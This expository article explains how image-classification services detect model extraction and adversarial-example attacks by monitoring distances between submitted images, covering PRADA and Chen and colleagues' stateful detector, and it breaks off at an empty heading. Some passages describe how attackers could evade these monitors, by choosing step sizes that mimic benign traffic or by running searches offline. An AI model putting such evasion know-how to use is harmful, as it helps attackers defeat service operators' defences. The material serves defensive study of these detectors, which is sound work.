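# Distance distributions for detecting adversarial query traffic against image classifiers

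## Why would a service compare the images people send it?

Distance-based query monitoring is a way to protect an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, from misuse. The operator records the images that users submit and measures the distances between them. Most users send largely unrelated pictures. Some attackers send long runs of pictures that a program has computed from one another, and the distances within such a run can reveal the attack. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed a detector of this kind to catch people copying a model. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed a related test to detect people searching for an image that the classifier gets wrong.

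### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 rows of 28 grey pixels, or 784 brightness values. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 3,072 values. Researchers usually scale the values to run from 0 to 1 and treat the list as coordinates. Each CIFAR-10 image is then a point in a 3,072-dimensional cube, and two images whose pixels barely differ are close together.

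A prediction service keeps a trained model on its own machines and answers requests over the internet. Customers never see the model's parameters. They typically pay per query, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025). A query here means one image sent for a prediction. The service can return a label alone or a label with a score. The documentation for AWS's *DetectLabels*, a commercial service, shows a seaside photograph labelled lighthouse (98.46), rock (79.21) and sea (75.06). Google Cloud scores its labels from 0 to 1 and gives one night scene 0.873 for "Street". Most of the research concerns a simpler classifier that picks one class from a fixed list. Chen and colleagues assume that it returns only the label, which gives an attacker less information than either commercial service does.

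### What the attacker wants

The attacker in this literature can submit any image and read the model's answer but cannot inspect the model itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this a black-box setting.

One goal is model extraction, which means training a substitute model on the target model's answers to many queries. The attacker may want predictions without paying for them, or a private copy for preparing other attacks. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, found 97 papers on stealing the behaviour of models, 47 of them about image classifiers, and list three common measures of success. Accuracy is the share of test images that the substitute classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the target. Transferability is the share of images built to fool the substitute that also fool the target.

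Extraction takes many queries because each answer reveals the model's behaviour at only one point in a very large space. Juuti and colleagues ran two attacks on an MNIST classifier, each limited to 102,400 queries and starting from ten real images per class. The substitute model from an older attack agreed with the target on 95.1% of test images, and the substitute from their own attack agreed on 97.9%.

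The other goal is an adversarial example, an image changed so slightly that a person would still name it correctly but the classifier gets it wrong. Formally, the attacker starts from an image x and looks for an x′ within a small distance ε of x that receives a different label. An attacker who has the model can calculate which way to change each pixel, but one who has only the service must use query-based search, a trial-and-error process of sending many variants of the same image and reading the answers.

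Such a search now takes far fewer queries than it once did. According to *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark of classifier robustness, the first attack that worked from labels alone took about a million queries for one image. Later ones needed tens of thousands, then a few thousand, and two needed fewer than a thousand. NIST puts recent techniques at typically under 1,000, while Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, still write of "up to tens of thousands" for label-only attacks. These figures probably differ partly because the count depends on how small a change the attacker insists on and whether the service returns scores. Even the shorter searches send hundreds of queries, and *Blacklight* (2020), which introduced another detector, notes that nearly all of an attack's queries are small perturbations of the same image.

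An attacker can also skip the search, because adversarial examples built against one model often fool another model trained for the same task. The attacker can train their own model, craft the image on it and submit that image to the service once. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of several hundred papers, stresses that this removes the need for direct access to the victim model during the attack. *BlackboxBench* (2023) scores 29 query-based methods partly by how many queries they use, and 30 methods that rely on transfer between models by success alone. A service's query records cannot reveal work the attacker did elsewhere, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own defence.

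How well transfer works against an unknown model is less certain. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) points out that evaluations often let the home-made model and the target share training data and class labels, an advantage a real attacker may not have. Some attackers therefore combine the two goals and extract a substitute first. Papernot and colleagues did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) and tried to limit the number of queries, partly because a large number "renders the adversarial behavior easy to detect".

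### Why one image is not enough

Detectors that inspect each image by itself have a poor record of catching doctored ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten such detectors and concluded that the properties people had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that adversarial images are hard to detect because a reliable detector could be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose a classifier has a detector that accepts clean images and rejects every misclassified image within distance ε of a clean one. If an attacker moves a clean image by at most ε/2, we can search everything within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the detector accepts. The search must succeed because the clean original is in that range. Any image it finds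 lies within ε of the original, so the classifier must label it correctly, or the detector would have rejected it. The classifier and detector together therefore withstand changes of up to ε/2, though the search is far too slow to run in practice. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers knew how to build, so those results were probably too optimistic.

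A single image may show no sign of model extraction. A photograph of a dog looks the same whether the sender wants to know the breed or wants a training example for a copy of the classifier.

An operator who keeps a record of past queries can compare the images with each other, and a detector that does this is called a stateful detector. Chen and colleagues explain that a search shows up in such a record because its queries are unusually close together. Each step of the attack changes the current image only a little. The attacker cannot tell from labels alone which direction is promising, so they also sample nearby points between steps. The argument for extraction is looser. Juuti and colleagues expect an attacker who computes images, and so controls their spacing, to produce distances that differ from those of benign traffic, meaning queries from people who only want the classifications.

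In the threat model, the operator sees every query and answer but does not know which attack to expect or what share of the traffic belongs to it. Lee and colleagues let the attacker mix in harmless images and use several accounts. Chen and colleagues assume that each account costs something to open, so cancelling accounts makes an attack expensive. A monitor does not have to work by account. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which concerns language models, allows its window to cover one account, a group of accounts or all the traffic in a short interval. NIST lists detecting suspicious queries among the defences against extraction, but warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around it.

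### Distance over pixels and over features

The usual measure is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance of school geometry carried into more dimensions. For images x and y with n pixel values each,

d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²).

The largest possible Euclidean distance between two CIFAR-10 images, from all black to all white, is √3,072, or about 55.4. Brightening every pixel by 0.05, which a viewer would hardly notice, moves an image by 0.05 × 55.4 ≈ 2.77.

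Pixel distance matches human judgement badly in some cases. A slight shift or rotation gives nearly every pixel in a photograph a neighbour's value, so the distance jumps although the picture looks the same. Chen and colleagues found that attackers could use this to evade a pixel-based test. They instead measured distance over features, which are numbers that a neural network computes from the image. They trained a similarity encoder, a network that maps images that look alike to nearby points, to turn each CIFAR-10 picture into 256 numbers. The distance formula is the same, but it uses the encoder's outputs, E(x) and E(y), instead of the pixels. Pixel and feature distances are on different scales, so a cut-off chosen for one can't be used for the other.

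### Four distances that are easy to confuse

In this example, each image has only two pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, and five images arrive in the order shown. The sender alternates between working on two pictures.

| Query | Pixel values | Distance from the previous query | Minimum distance | k-nearest-neighbour distance, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | – | – | – |
| 2 | (30, 40) | 50 | 50 | – |
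| 3 | (3, 4) | 45 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | (33, 44) | 50 | 5 | 27.5 |
| 5 | (6, 8) | 45 | 5 | 7.5 |

A pairwise distance is the distance between two queries. For example, five queries form ten pairs, whose distances might be 5, 5, 5, 10, 40, 45, 45, 50, 50 and 55. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of queries, so a client who sends 6,000 images creates about 18 million pairs.

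The third column gives the four distances between consecutive queries. All four are large, so anyone who looked only at them would think the sender never repeats anything.

The minimum distance is the distance from a new query to the closest earlier query that the detector compares it with. In the toy example, it falls to 5 at the third query and stays there, because each new image is a near copy of an earlier one. The detector's design determines which earlier queries are compared. PRADA compares an image only with earlier ones that the classifier put in the same class, and keeps only some of those. The paper's abstract refers to the distribution of "consecutive API queries", but the algorithm stores minimum distances, and the columns for these two measures in the toy example are very different.

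The k-nearest-neighbour distance is the mean distance from a new query to its k closest earlier queries. With k = 2, it stays high at the third and fourth queries, which each have only one earlier near copy, and drops to 7.5 at the fifth, which has two. A long run of variants therefore lowers the distance, but one accidental duplicate has little effect. Using this measure delays detection, because the detector cannot assess a query until k earlier ones exist. Chen and colleagues use k = 50.

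### Counting the errors

A detector raises an alarm when a measurement passes a cut-off called the threshold. With a threshold of 10 on the k-nearest-neighbour distance, the fifth toy query would set off an alarm and the others would not. Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The detection rate is the share of attack queries, or of attacks, that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign queries, sequences or clients that it flags. Interpreting either rate requires knowing which of these units it counts.

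Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that 0.1% of benign queries would raise an alarm. If false alarms occur randomly and independently, the probability of at least one in 50 benign queries is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. For 6,000 queries, it is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.8%, so almost every honest heavy user would eventually be flagged.

Real false alarms cluster among a few clients, because some honest users send similar images, such as stills from a surveillance camera. An operator therefore can't tell from the rate per query how many customers will complain. If 1,000 benign clients send 6,000 queries each, and a detector flags every query from one camera owner and none from anyone else, the false alarm rate is again 0.1% per query, and it is also 0.1% per client.

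Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 benign clients with 6,000 queries each, split each client's stream into 120 chunks of 50, and counted every chunk with at least one alarm as a false positive. If only one chunk contained an alarm, the false positive rate would be 0.03% by chunk but 3.3% by client.

Detection rates shift in the same way. The Boundary Attack, a label-only search, needed 14,720 queries on average against the detector of Chen and colleagues and set off 288 alarms, or 2% of its queries. The rate is this low because the detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can test the next one, and it starts over after each alarm. But one alarm is enough to cancel an account, so Chen and colleagues report alarms per attack, which they interpret as the number of accounts an attacker would have to open.

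The unit used to calculate a false positive rate can change even within a single paper. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues define the rate as the share of benign sequences that their detector flags. In another, they define it as the share of flagged queries that belong to no attack, which depends on how much attack traffic the test contained. In that second experiment, they define the true positive rate as the share of flagged queries that do belong to an attack, so the two rates should add up to 1. One reported pair is 0.28 and 1.00, which suggests that the calculation did not follow the stated definitions.

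## What shape do the distances between ordinary images take?

PRADA looks for attackers by checking whether a client's distances depart from a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. The check is only useful if honest clients' distances follow that curve. Juuti and colleagues argue that they should, because the distance between two random points in a bounded space such as a cube "almost fits a normal (Gaussian) distribution". They reason that benign users' distances should behave similarly, since these users pick images in a natural and consistent way.

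The statement about random points is correct for a cube with many dimensions. But photographs are not random points, and PRADA tests minimum distances, which are distributed differently from pairwise distances.

### Images made of random pixels

Distances between points in a bounded space do not always follow a bell curve. For example, if two points are chosen uniformly at random on a line of length 1, the probability density of the distance v between them is 2(1 − v), which is highest at v = 0 and falls linearly to zero at v = 1.

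For their claim, Juuti and colleagues cite a textbook on geometric probability and Philip's *The Probability Distribution of the Distance Between Two Random Points*, which derives the exact distribution for a three-dimensional box. In a cube with sides of length 1, the mean distance is 0.6617 and the mean squared distance is 1/2, so the standard deviation is √(0.5 − 0.6617²), or about 0.249. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give about 1 pair in 250 a negative distance, because zero is only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. Philip does not claim that the distribution is normal, and reports that the four-dimensional problem led to unsolvable integrals. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so a claim about the distances between them needs another argument.

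The central limit theorem provides one. It states that the sum of many independent random numbers is close to normal, whatever the distribution of each number, as long as no few of them dominate. A squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term for each pixel value. Let X and Y be the values of the same pixel in two images, independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gap t between them has density 2(1 − t), so

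mean of (X − Y)² = ∫₀¹ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2(1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6,

mean of (X − Y)⁴ = ∫₀¹ t⁴ · 2(1 − t) dt = 2(1/5 − 1/6) = 1/15,

variance of (X − Y)² = 1/15 − (1/6)² = 7/180.

Over n independent pixel values, the squared distance S has mean n/6 and variance 7n/180, and for large n it is nearly normal. The distance itself is √S. Since S rarely strays far from its mean, the square root is almost a straight line over the range that matters, with slope 1/(2√(n/6)), and a straight-line function of a normal quantity is also normal. Its variance is the variance of S times the slope squared:

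(7n/180) × 6/(4n) = 7/120.

The distance between two random images is therefore close to normal, with mean √(n/6) and standard deviation √(7/120) ≈ 0.24. The mean is 11.4 for images the size of MNIST digits (n = 784) and 22.6 for images the size of CIFAR-10 photographs (n = 3,072). About 95% of pairs of CIFAR-10-size images are between 22.2 and 23.1 apart, although distances up to 55.4 are possible.

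The approximation is already close in ten dimensions. A simulation of ten million pairs in MathWorks' *How Far Apart Are Two Random Points in a Hypercube?* gave a mean distance of 1.2675, less than 2% below √(10/6), which is 1.291. *Random geometric graphs in high dimension* (Erba, Ariosto and colleagues, 2020) also found that calculations based on the central limit theorem worked well from about ten dimensions. The theorem applies directly to one group of benign clients in the PRADA experiments, who sent images of uniformly random pixels.

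### Why random distances bunch together

The standard deviation in this derivation does not depend on n, while the mean grows with √n. The standard deviation is 2.1% of the mean for random MNIST-sized images and 1.1% for random CIFAR-sized ones. As dimensions are added, nearly all pairs of points end up almost equally far apart, which mathematicians call the concentration of distances.

Distances also concentrate when pixel values aren't uniformly distributed. If pixel values are independent with variance σ², their mean squared difference is 2σ², so a typical distance between two images with n pixel values is √(2nσ²). *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) gives this distance as √(2n) for normally distributed values with variance 1. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds that, after standardising, the relative spread of distances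 shrinks with dimension in the same way for uniform, normal, heavy-tailed and sparse data.

This makes it hard to search a collection for the best match, because the nearest item is hardly nearer than the rest. But it would make slightly altered copies of an image easy for a query monitor to detect. Among random CIFAR-sized images, the distance between an image and a copy with every pixel brightened by 0.05 would be more than 80 standard deviations below the mean, too far to be mistaken for a coincidence.

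### Photographs

In a photograph, if one pixel shows blue sky, the next one probably does too. Ruderman (1994) describes natural images as an infinitesimally small part of the space of possible images. They also do not follow a normal distribution or any other elementary distribution commonly used to model images.

Correlation between pixels widens the distribution of distances. Suppose CIFAR-sized images consist of 64 grey squares, each 4 by 4 pixels with its own random brightness. Each square contributes 48 identical values (16 pixels in three colours), so only 64 of the 3,072 values are independent. The mean distance is still about 22.6, but the standard deviation is √48 times as large as with independent pixels, or about 1.7. The distances still form a rough bell curve because 64 independent terms are enough to produce one.

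The bell curve breaks down when a few patterns account for most of the variation. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, splits the variation in a collection of images into uncorrelated patterns, such as overall brightness or a contrast between top and bottom, and gives the variance λ of each. A common measure of the effective number of dimensions is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²).

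This equals n if all the variances are equal. If overall brightness accounts for half the variance and the other 3,071 patterns share the rest equally, it is about 4. The squared distance between two images is then roughly a constant plus the square of their difference in brightness. Even if brightness is normally distributed, the squared difference clusters near zero and has a long right tail, which gives the distances a similar skewed shape. Adding pixels would not change this, because a sharper picture of the same scene has the same overall brightness.

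Groups of similar images also change the shape. Suppose a share w of all pairs come from the same class. The density of the distance v over all pairs is then a mixture,

f(v) = w · f_same(v) + (1 − w) · f_different(v),

and with ten equally common classes, w is about 0.1. Two normal groups of equal size and spread produce two separate peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. With less separation they merge into one hump, which may be flatter than a normal curve or, if the groups differ in size, lopsided.

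The effect varies between image collections. *Expressive Score-Based Priors for Distribution Matching with Geometry-Preserving Regularization* (2025) plots histograms of distances within and between classes. For MNIST and USPS, two sets of handwritten digits, pixel distances separate pairs showing the same digit from pairs showing different ones. For CelebA, a set of celebrity faces sorted here by hair colour, pixel distances hardly separate same-class pairs from different-class pairs, but features from CLIP, a neural network trained on images and captions, separate them clearly. A feature histogram can therefore have structure that the pixel histogram of the same images lacks.

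PRADA avoids this mixture by comparing images only within a predicted class, but a class can still contain clusters, such as several pictures of one road sign. *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity* (2026) describes the pairwise distances of structured data as having several peaks, the first made up of pairs from the same structure. An honest client who sends successive video frames would add such a peak near zero.

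In *The Distribution Family of Similarity Distances*, Burghouts, Smeulders and Geusebroek (2007) argued that distances between image features follow a Weibull distribution, which can skew left or right, rather than a normal one. They later withdrew their theorems because the reasoning was too simple to prove the claim. Their experiments may still describe the features they tested, but they do not establish a general alternative to the normal distribution.

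### The closest of many images

Even if pairwise distances were perfectly normal, the minimum distance would not be. Suppose a new image has m earlier images to compare with, and each distance independently has probability F(u) of being at most u. The minimum is greater than u only if all m distances are, so

P(minimum > u) = (1 − F(u))ᵐ.

One small distance is enough to make the minimum unusually small, but the minimum is unusually large only if every distance is large. The minimum's distribution therefore has a longer left tail, and it moves left as m grows. The table applies the formula to normally distributed distances. Its middle columns are in standard deviations from the mean pairwise distance, and its last column converts the mean minimum into pixel distance for random CIFAR-sized images.

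| Earlier images (m) | Mean minimum | Median minimum | Middle 90% of minimums | Mean minimum in pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.64 to 1.64 | 22.63 |
| 10 | −1.54 | −1.50 | −2.57 to −0.65 | 22.26 |
| 100 | −2.51 | −2.46 | −3.28 to −1.89 | 22.02 |
| 1,000 | −3.24 | −3.20 | −3.88 to −2.75 | 21.84 |

At m = 100, the middle 90% of minimums extends 0.82 below the median but only 0.57 above it. A client's record also combines minimums for different values of m, because the second image is compared with one earlier image and the thousandth with 999. If a client sent only random noise, its minimum distances would still drift downwards. PRADA slows the drift by comparing each new image with only some of the earlier ones.

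Extreme value theory, which studies the largest and smallest of many draws, gives the limiting shape for large m. *PRIVET* (Szatkownik, Decelle and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nearest-neighbour distances to test whether image generators reproduce their training images. Like a query monitor, the method checks whether a new image is suspiciously close to a reference set.

They distinguish two cases. If pairwise distances have a normal lower tail, as they expect for data with many intrinsic dimensions, the minimum of m distances approaches a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a fixed shape, as m grows. Its centre lies about √(2 ln m) standard deviations below the mean distance. This formula becomes accurate slowly. At m = 1,000 it gives 3.72 standard deviations, while the exact mean of the minimum is 3.24 below.

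Data with few intrinsic dimensions lead to a Weibull distribution. The intrinsic dimension d is, roughly, the number of independent ways in which an image can change and still belong to the collection. The expected number of earlier images within a small distance u of the new one is then proportional to m·uᵈ. If c is the constant of proportionality, the probability that there are none is

P(minimum > u) ≈ exp(−c·m·uᵈ).

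The typical minimum distance shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/d). Ten times as many earlier images reduce it by 68% if d = 2, but only by 21% if d = 10. In practice, d has to come from data. *Pairwise distortion distribution for compression and quantization* (2026) proposes a way to estimate a related notion of dimension from the pairwise distances.

In the Weibull case, minimum distances can look normal to a normality test even when pairwise distances do not. The Weibull curve has a long right tail when d = 2, is almost symmetric and close to a normal curve when d is about 3.6, and is increasingly skewed to the left for larger d. It depends only on how pairwise distances behave close to zero, so their overall distribution need not be normal.

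Szatkownik and colleagues tested the theory on several datasets, including CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet. They removed exact duplicates, measured each training image's distance to its nearest neighbour, fitted a limiting curve to the smallest distances and tested it on held-out images. The curve generally fitted well, with larger deviations for CelebA. But the fit for CIFAR-10 used only the part of the distribution between its lowest 0.1% and 2%, and where a histogram had several peaks, the fit stayed within the first one. These results support extreme value theory for unusually close neighbours, but they don't establish the shape of the whole distribution, which a normality test examines. They also exclude the exact repeats that honest users may send.

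### Distances that share an image

The m distances are all measured from the same new image, so they are correlated, although the calculation for the minimum treated them as independent. An image full of black and white pixels is farther from almost every other image than a mid-grey one. For uniform random pixels, the formulas of Erba and colleagues give a covariance of 1/180 per pixel between two squared distances that share an image. The variance of each squared distance is 7/180 per pixel, so the correlation is 1/7.

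In the normal approximation, each distance then has a part that belongs to the new image, with 1/7 of the variance, and an independent part with the other 6/7. If Z₀, Z₁, …, Zₘ are independent standard normal numbers, the minimum in standard deviations from the mean is

√(1/7) · Z₀ + √(6/7) · min(Z₁, …, Zₘ).

At m = 100, the mean of the minimum distance is 2.3 standard deviations below the pairwise mean, compared with 2.5 for independent distances. The shared part accounts for nearly half the variance of the minimum. Because that part is normally distributed, a histogram of minimums from many queries is less lopsided than the table suggests. These figures are only a guide for long streams of queries, because the theorem Erba and colleagues use assumes a fixed number of images as the number of pixels grows.

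Dependence between distances matters less when only a single extreme is taken over the whole collection. *Maximum interpoint distance of high-dimensional random vectors* (2023) proves that the largest distance among all pairs still approaches a Gumbel distribution under suitable conditions, partly because two distances that share a point are very rarely both extreme. But PRADA records a minimum for every query, so its data still reflect differences between the queries.

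With photographs, these differences need not be normal. A plain picture of the sky may have many close neighbours in a client's record, while a crowded street scene may have none. To derive the Gumbel curve, Szatkownik and colleagues assume that an image's position has little effect on the mean and spread of its distances to others. This assumption may be reasonable for a uniform collection, but it is harder to defend for a client who sends both sky and street scenes.

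Averaging the distances to several neighbours probably makes the distribution more regular. *Distance statistics in random media* (2015) shows that the distance from a point to its kth nearest neighbour among randomly scattered points approaches a normal distribution as k grows. Chen and colleagues' detector averages in this way, but it needs only a threshold and does not assume a normal distribution.

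Neither the central limit theorem nor extreme value theory establishes that benign minimum distances should be normal. They may happen to be nearly normal because of the data's intrinsic dimension or a varied mix of images, but a different set of honest clients may produce a distribution with several peaks or a long tail. An operator therefore has to measure the distances on the service's own traffic. Juuti and colleagues found nearly normal distances for some benign image sets and clear departures from normality for others, and they treat their test's cut-off as specific to the application.

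## What shape do the distances between attack queries take?

An attacker who computes query images usually controls the distances between them through one or two settings of the attack program, so much of the distance histogram is predictable from those settings.

### A fixed step from every image

An attacker copying a classifier may start with only about a hundred real images. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues first tried to make up the shortage with random noise, but the substitute models did not learn from it. They then introduced Jacobian-based augmentation, which computes new images from those already sent to the classifier.

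The attacker sends the real images, or seeds, and trains a first substitute on the answers. Because the attacker has the substitute's parameters, they can calculate how its score for the label the target gave would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These rates of change are entries in the Jacobian matrix, hence the name. Each image x then produces one new query,

x′ = x + λ · sign(J(x)),

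where J(x) holds the rate of change for every pixel and "sign" turns each rate into +1 or −1. The attacker sends the new images, retrains the substitute on all the answers and repeats the process. The collection doubles each round, so 100 seeds become 6,400 images after six rounds.

Every pixel changes by exactly λ, up or down, so a new image with n pixels lies √(nλ²) = λ√n from its parent. Papernot and colleagues used λ = 0.1 on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, which gives a distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, about 36 standard deviations below the mean of 11.4 for random images. Real digits are closer together than random images because they share a black background, but their distances vary from pair to pair, while a new image is always the same distance from its parent.

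The distances from this attack should therefore form a broad hump from the seeds and a narrow spike from the synthetic queries. Juuti and colleagues plotted minimum distances for the first 200 queries of such an attack on MNIST, half of which were seeds. They found spikes, which they attribute to the synthetic queries, and less frequent distances that came mostly from the seeds.

The number 2.8 depends on the pixel scale. Juuti and colleagues scale pixels from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance compared with a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker changes each pixel by the same share of its range, the spike moves to twice the distance and keeps its position relative to the benign distances. But a raw step of 0.1 on the wider scale changes the picture only half as much.

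Clipping also moves the spike. A black pixel cannot get darker, so an attacker who has to send valid images must clip pixel values to the allowed range. If a share c of the pixels cannot move, the distance falls to λ√((1 − c)n). With half the pixels stuck, a distance of 2.8 falls to 2.0. Since c differs between images, the spike becomes a narrow hump.

The published algorithm has no clipping step, but the measurements of Juuti and colleagues suggest that they clipped their images. They report an average length of 10.3 for random changes of ±64/255 of the pixel range to MNIST digits. Without clipping, the length would be 14.05 on their scale. The squared ratio of these lengths is 0.54, which is what we would expect if slightly more than half of the pixel changes remained after clipping. This is plausible because most pixels in the digits are close to pure black or white, so about half of all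 random changes would push them out of range.

### When the nearest query is not the parent

In later rounds, the closest earlier query may be a sibling. Every image gets another child in each round, computed with a newer substitute. Suppose the old and new substitutes disagree about the sign for a share q of the pixels. The two children then differ by 2λ at those pixels and nowhere else, so without clipping they are

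2λ√(qn)

apart. This is less than λ√n whenever q is below 1/4. In the MNIST example, siblings with q = 0.1 are only 1.8 apart, and if retraining changes no signs they are identical. Juuti and colleagues illustrate a similar problem with two-dimensional toy data, where queries start to overlap if the substitute changes too little between rounds.

A later version of the attack, in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), can produce such close relatives in another way, by reversing the sign of λ every three rounds. An image that steps backwards undoes part of the previous step and lands 2λ√(qn) from its grandparent, where q is now the share of signs that changed between the two steps. Reversing the sign raised a substitute's agreement with an MNIST network from 78.0% to 89.3%. Papernot et al. also tried limiting the attacker to 400 new images per round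 after the first few rounds, which makes the spike smaller but leaves it at the same distance. The limit cut the total from 102,400 queries to 3,600, and agreement was 82.9%.

### Random targets and colour shifts

Juuti and colleagues modified the Jacobian step to explore more directions. Their random-target attack picks a random class for each new query and moves the image towards it in several small steps. A pixel may go up in one step and down in the next, so its total change can be anything up to λ. The distance λ√n is therefore an upper limit, and the spike is wider and lower.

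They also used a larger λ of 64/255. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this limits the distance to 7.0 for an MNIST digit and 13.9 for a colour traffic sign of 32 by 32 pixels. For traffic signs, the resulting distances happened to fit the normal distribution of the real photographs. An attacker can therefore hide the spike by choosing λ, but the choice also affects the substitute model. A large λ helped on MNIST. On traffic signs, it made adversarial examples transfer better but reduced the substitute's agreement with the target.

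Their colour-shift attack adds the same random amount to every pixel in a colour channel, without using the substitute to design queries. If each of the three channels moves by exactly λ, up or down, the distance is again λ√n, or about 5.4 for a traffic sign with λ = 25/255. Each image then has only eight possible variants, so an attacker who picks among them at random will sometimes send the same one twice. If the amounts vary in size, the distances spread out.

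### Halving the distance

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied models without any real examples. One of their methods uses line search to find points close to the boundary between two classes. The attacker starts with two points that have different labels, queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still have different labels, and repeats the process on that half.

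In a binary search between two images a distance D apart, the jth midpoint is D/2ʲ from the nearest earlier point. For random MNIST-sized images, D ≈ 11.4, so the first four distances are about 5.7, 2.9, 1.4 and 0.7. After 14 halvings, the distance is below 0.001. Many such searches together produce a row of spikes in the distance distribution, which get closer together towards zero.

These spikes appear only if the attacker runs the search on the service. Juuti and colleagues describe the method as a search for the substitute's boundary. An attacker could run that search on their own machine and send only the final points, so the service would never receive the intermediate ones.

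For small neural networks, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues found line search little better than sending uniformly random points. Random points would also pass a normality test. For larger networks, though, an attacker would probably need too many of them. When Juuti and colleagues ran the line-search attack on an MNIST network with 486,011 parameters, the substitute agreed with the target on only 6.3% of test images after 102,400 queries.

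### Samples around one image

An attacker looking for an adversarial example has less freedom to spread queries out, because the final image must stay within ε of the original. *Blacklight* argues that a successful search must therefore include at least two queries that differ only slightly. The limit alone does not prove this, since an attacker might never send the original and might find a suitable image on the first try. But any two queries within ε of the original are fairly close to each other. If no pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image may change by more than 0.05, two such queries are at most 5.5 apart (0.1 × √3,072), and two picked uniformly at random would typically be 2.3 apart.

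Ordinary photographs are rarely that close to many others. Chen and colleagues measured the mean pixel distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to its 50 nearest neighbours, and it was below 5.07 for only 0.1% of the training images.

In practice, attackers sample much more tightly. One group of methods estimates the gradient, the direction in which the score for the attacker's chosen label rises fastest. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) does this with natural evolution strategies (NES). From the current image x, the attacker draws a normally distributed random number for each pixel, multiplies these numbers by a small σ, and sends two queries, one with the noise added and one with it subtracted. If the first gets the higher score, the noise points in a useful direction. The attacker combines 50 such queries into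 an estimate, moves each pixel by about 0.01 and starts a new batch.

The length of this noise follows a chi distribution, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) uses to model attack queries. With thousands of pixels, this distribution is close to a narrow bell curve with mean σ√n and standard deviation σ/√2. For σ = 0.001 and a CIFAR-sized image, each sample lies about 0.055 from x, give or take 0.0007. Two samples with independent noise are √2 times as far from each other, or about 0.078. The next batch starts about 0.55 away. The minimum distances should therefore form a tall spike near 0.08 and a much smaller one near 0.55, which comes from the first query of each batch.

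If the service returns only labels, the attacker has no scores to compare. Ilyas and colleagues replace each score with 50 further queries, in which every pixel shifts by a random amount between −μ and μ, and count how often the chosen label appears. A uniform shift has variance μ²/3, so a sample's typical distance from the centre is μ√(n/3). With μ = 0.001 and 3,072 values, this is

0.001 × √(3,072/3) = 0.032,

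which matches the distance that Chen and colleagues report. Two samples from the same group are typically 0.045 apart, less than a hundredth of the 5.07 for photographs. Chen and colleagues also tried μ = 0.064, for which the formula gives 2.05. They report 2.32, and clipping cannot explain the difference because it would shorten the distance.

An attacker may not be able to use such small shifts on a real service. An ordinary image file stores brightness in 256 levels, spaced 0.0039 apart on this scale. If the centre is a stored image, saving the file rounds away any shift of at most 0.001. The attacker would then send 50 exact duplicates and learn nothing, so they would need a larger μ.

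### Steps that shrink

Other searches follow the boundary between the correct class and a wrong one. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that already has a wrong label, such as random noise or a picture of another class. The attacker then moves towards the original image while keeping the wrong label.

If the current image is at distance d from the original, the attacker takes a random sideways step of length a·d and, if the label is still wrong, a small step of length b·d toward the original. With a = 0.1, the sideways steps have length 2 when d is 20 and length 0.1 when d is 1. The service also records rejected attempts, which are at the same distance from the current image as accepted ones.

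Each successful inward step multiplies d by 1 − b, so the queries have no fixed spacing that would produce a single spike. If a, b and the success rate stayed constant, the attacker would send as many queries with steps between 1 and 2 as with steps between 0.5 and 1. The density of the step length v would then be proportional to 1/v, which rises steeply as v approaches zero and has a long right tail. The real attack adjusts a and b as it runs, aiming for about half the sideways steps to keep the wrong label. As the search converges, b shrinks towards zero, so even more queries should collect at short distances.

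Later attacks mix these patterns. According to *Blacklight*, HopSkipJump alternates between a binary search for the boundary and a gradient estimate, so its queries should include both halving distances and tight groups. Hooda and colleagues note that SurFree and Square also sample nearby points to choose a direction, although they do not estimate a gradient.

### Photographs and generated images

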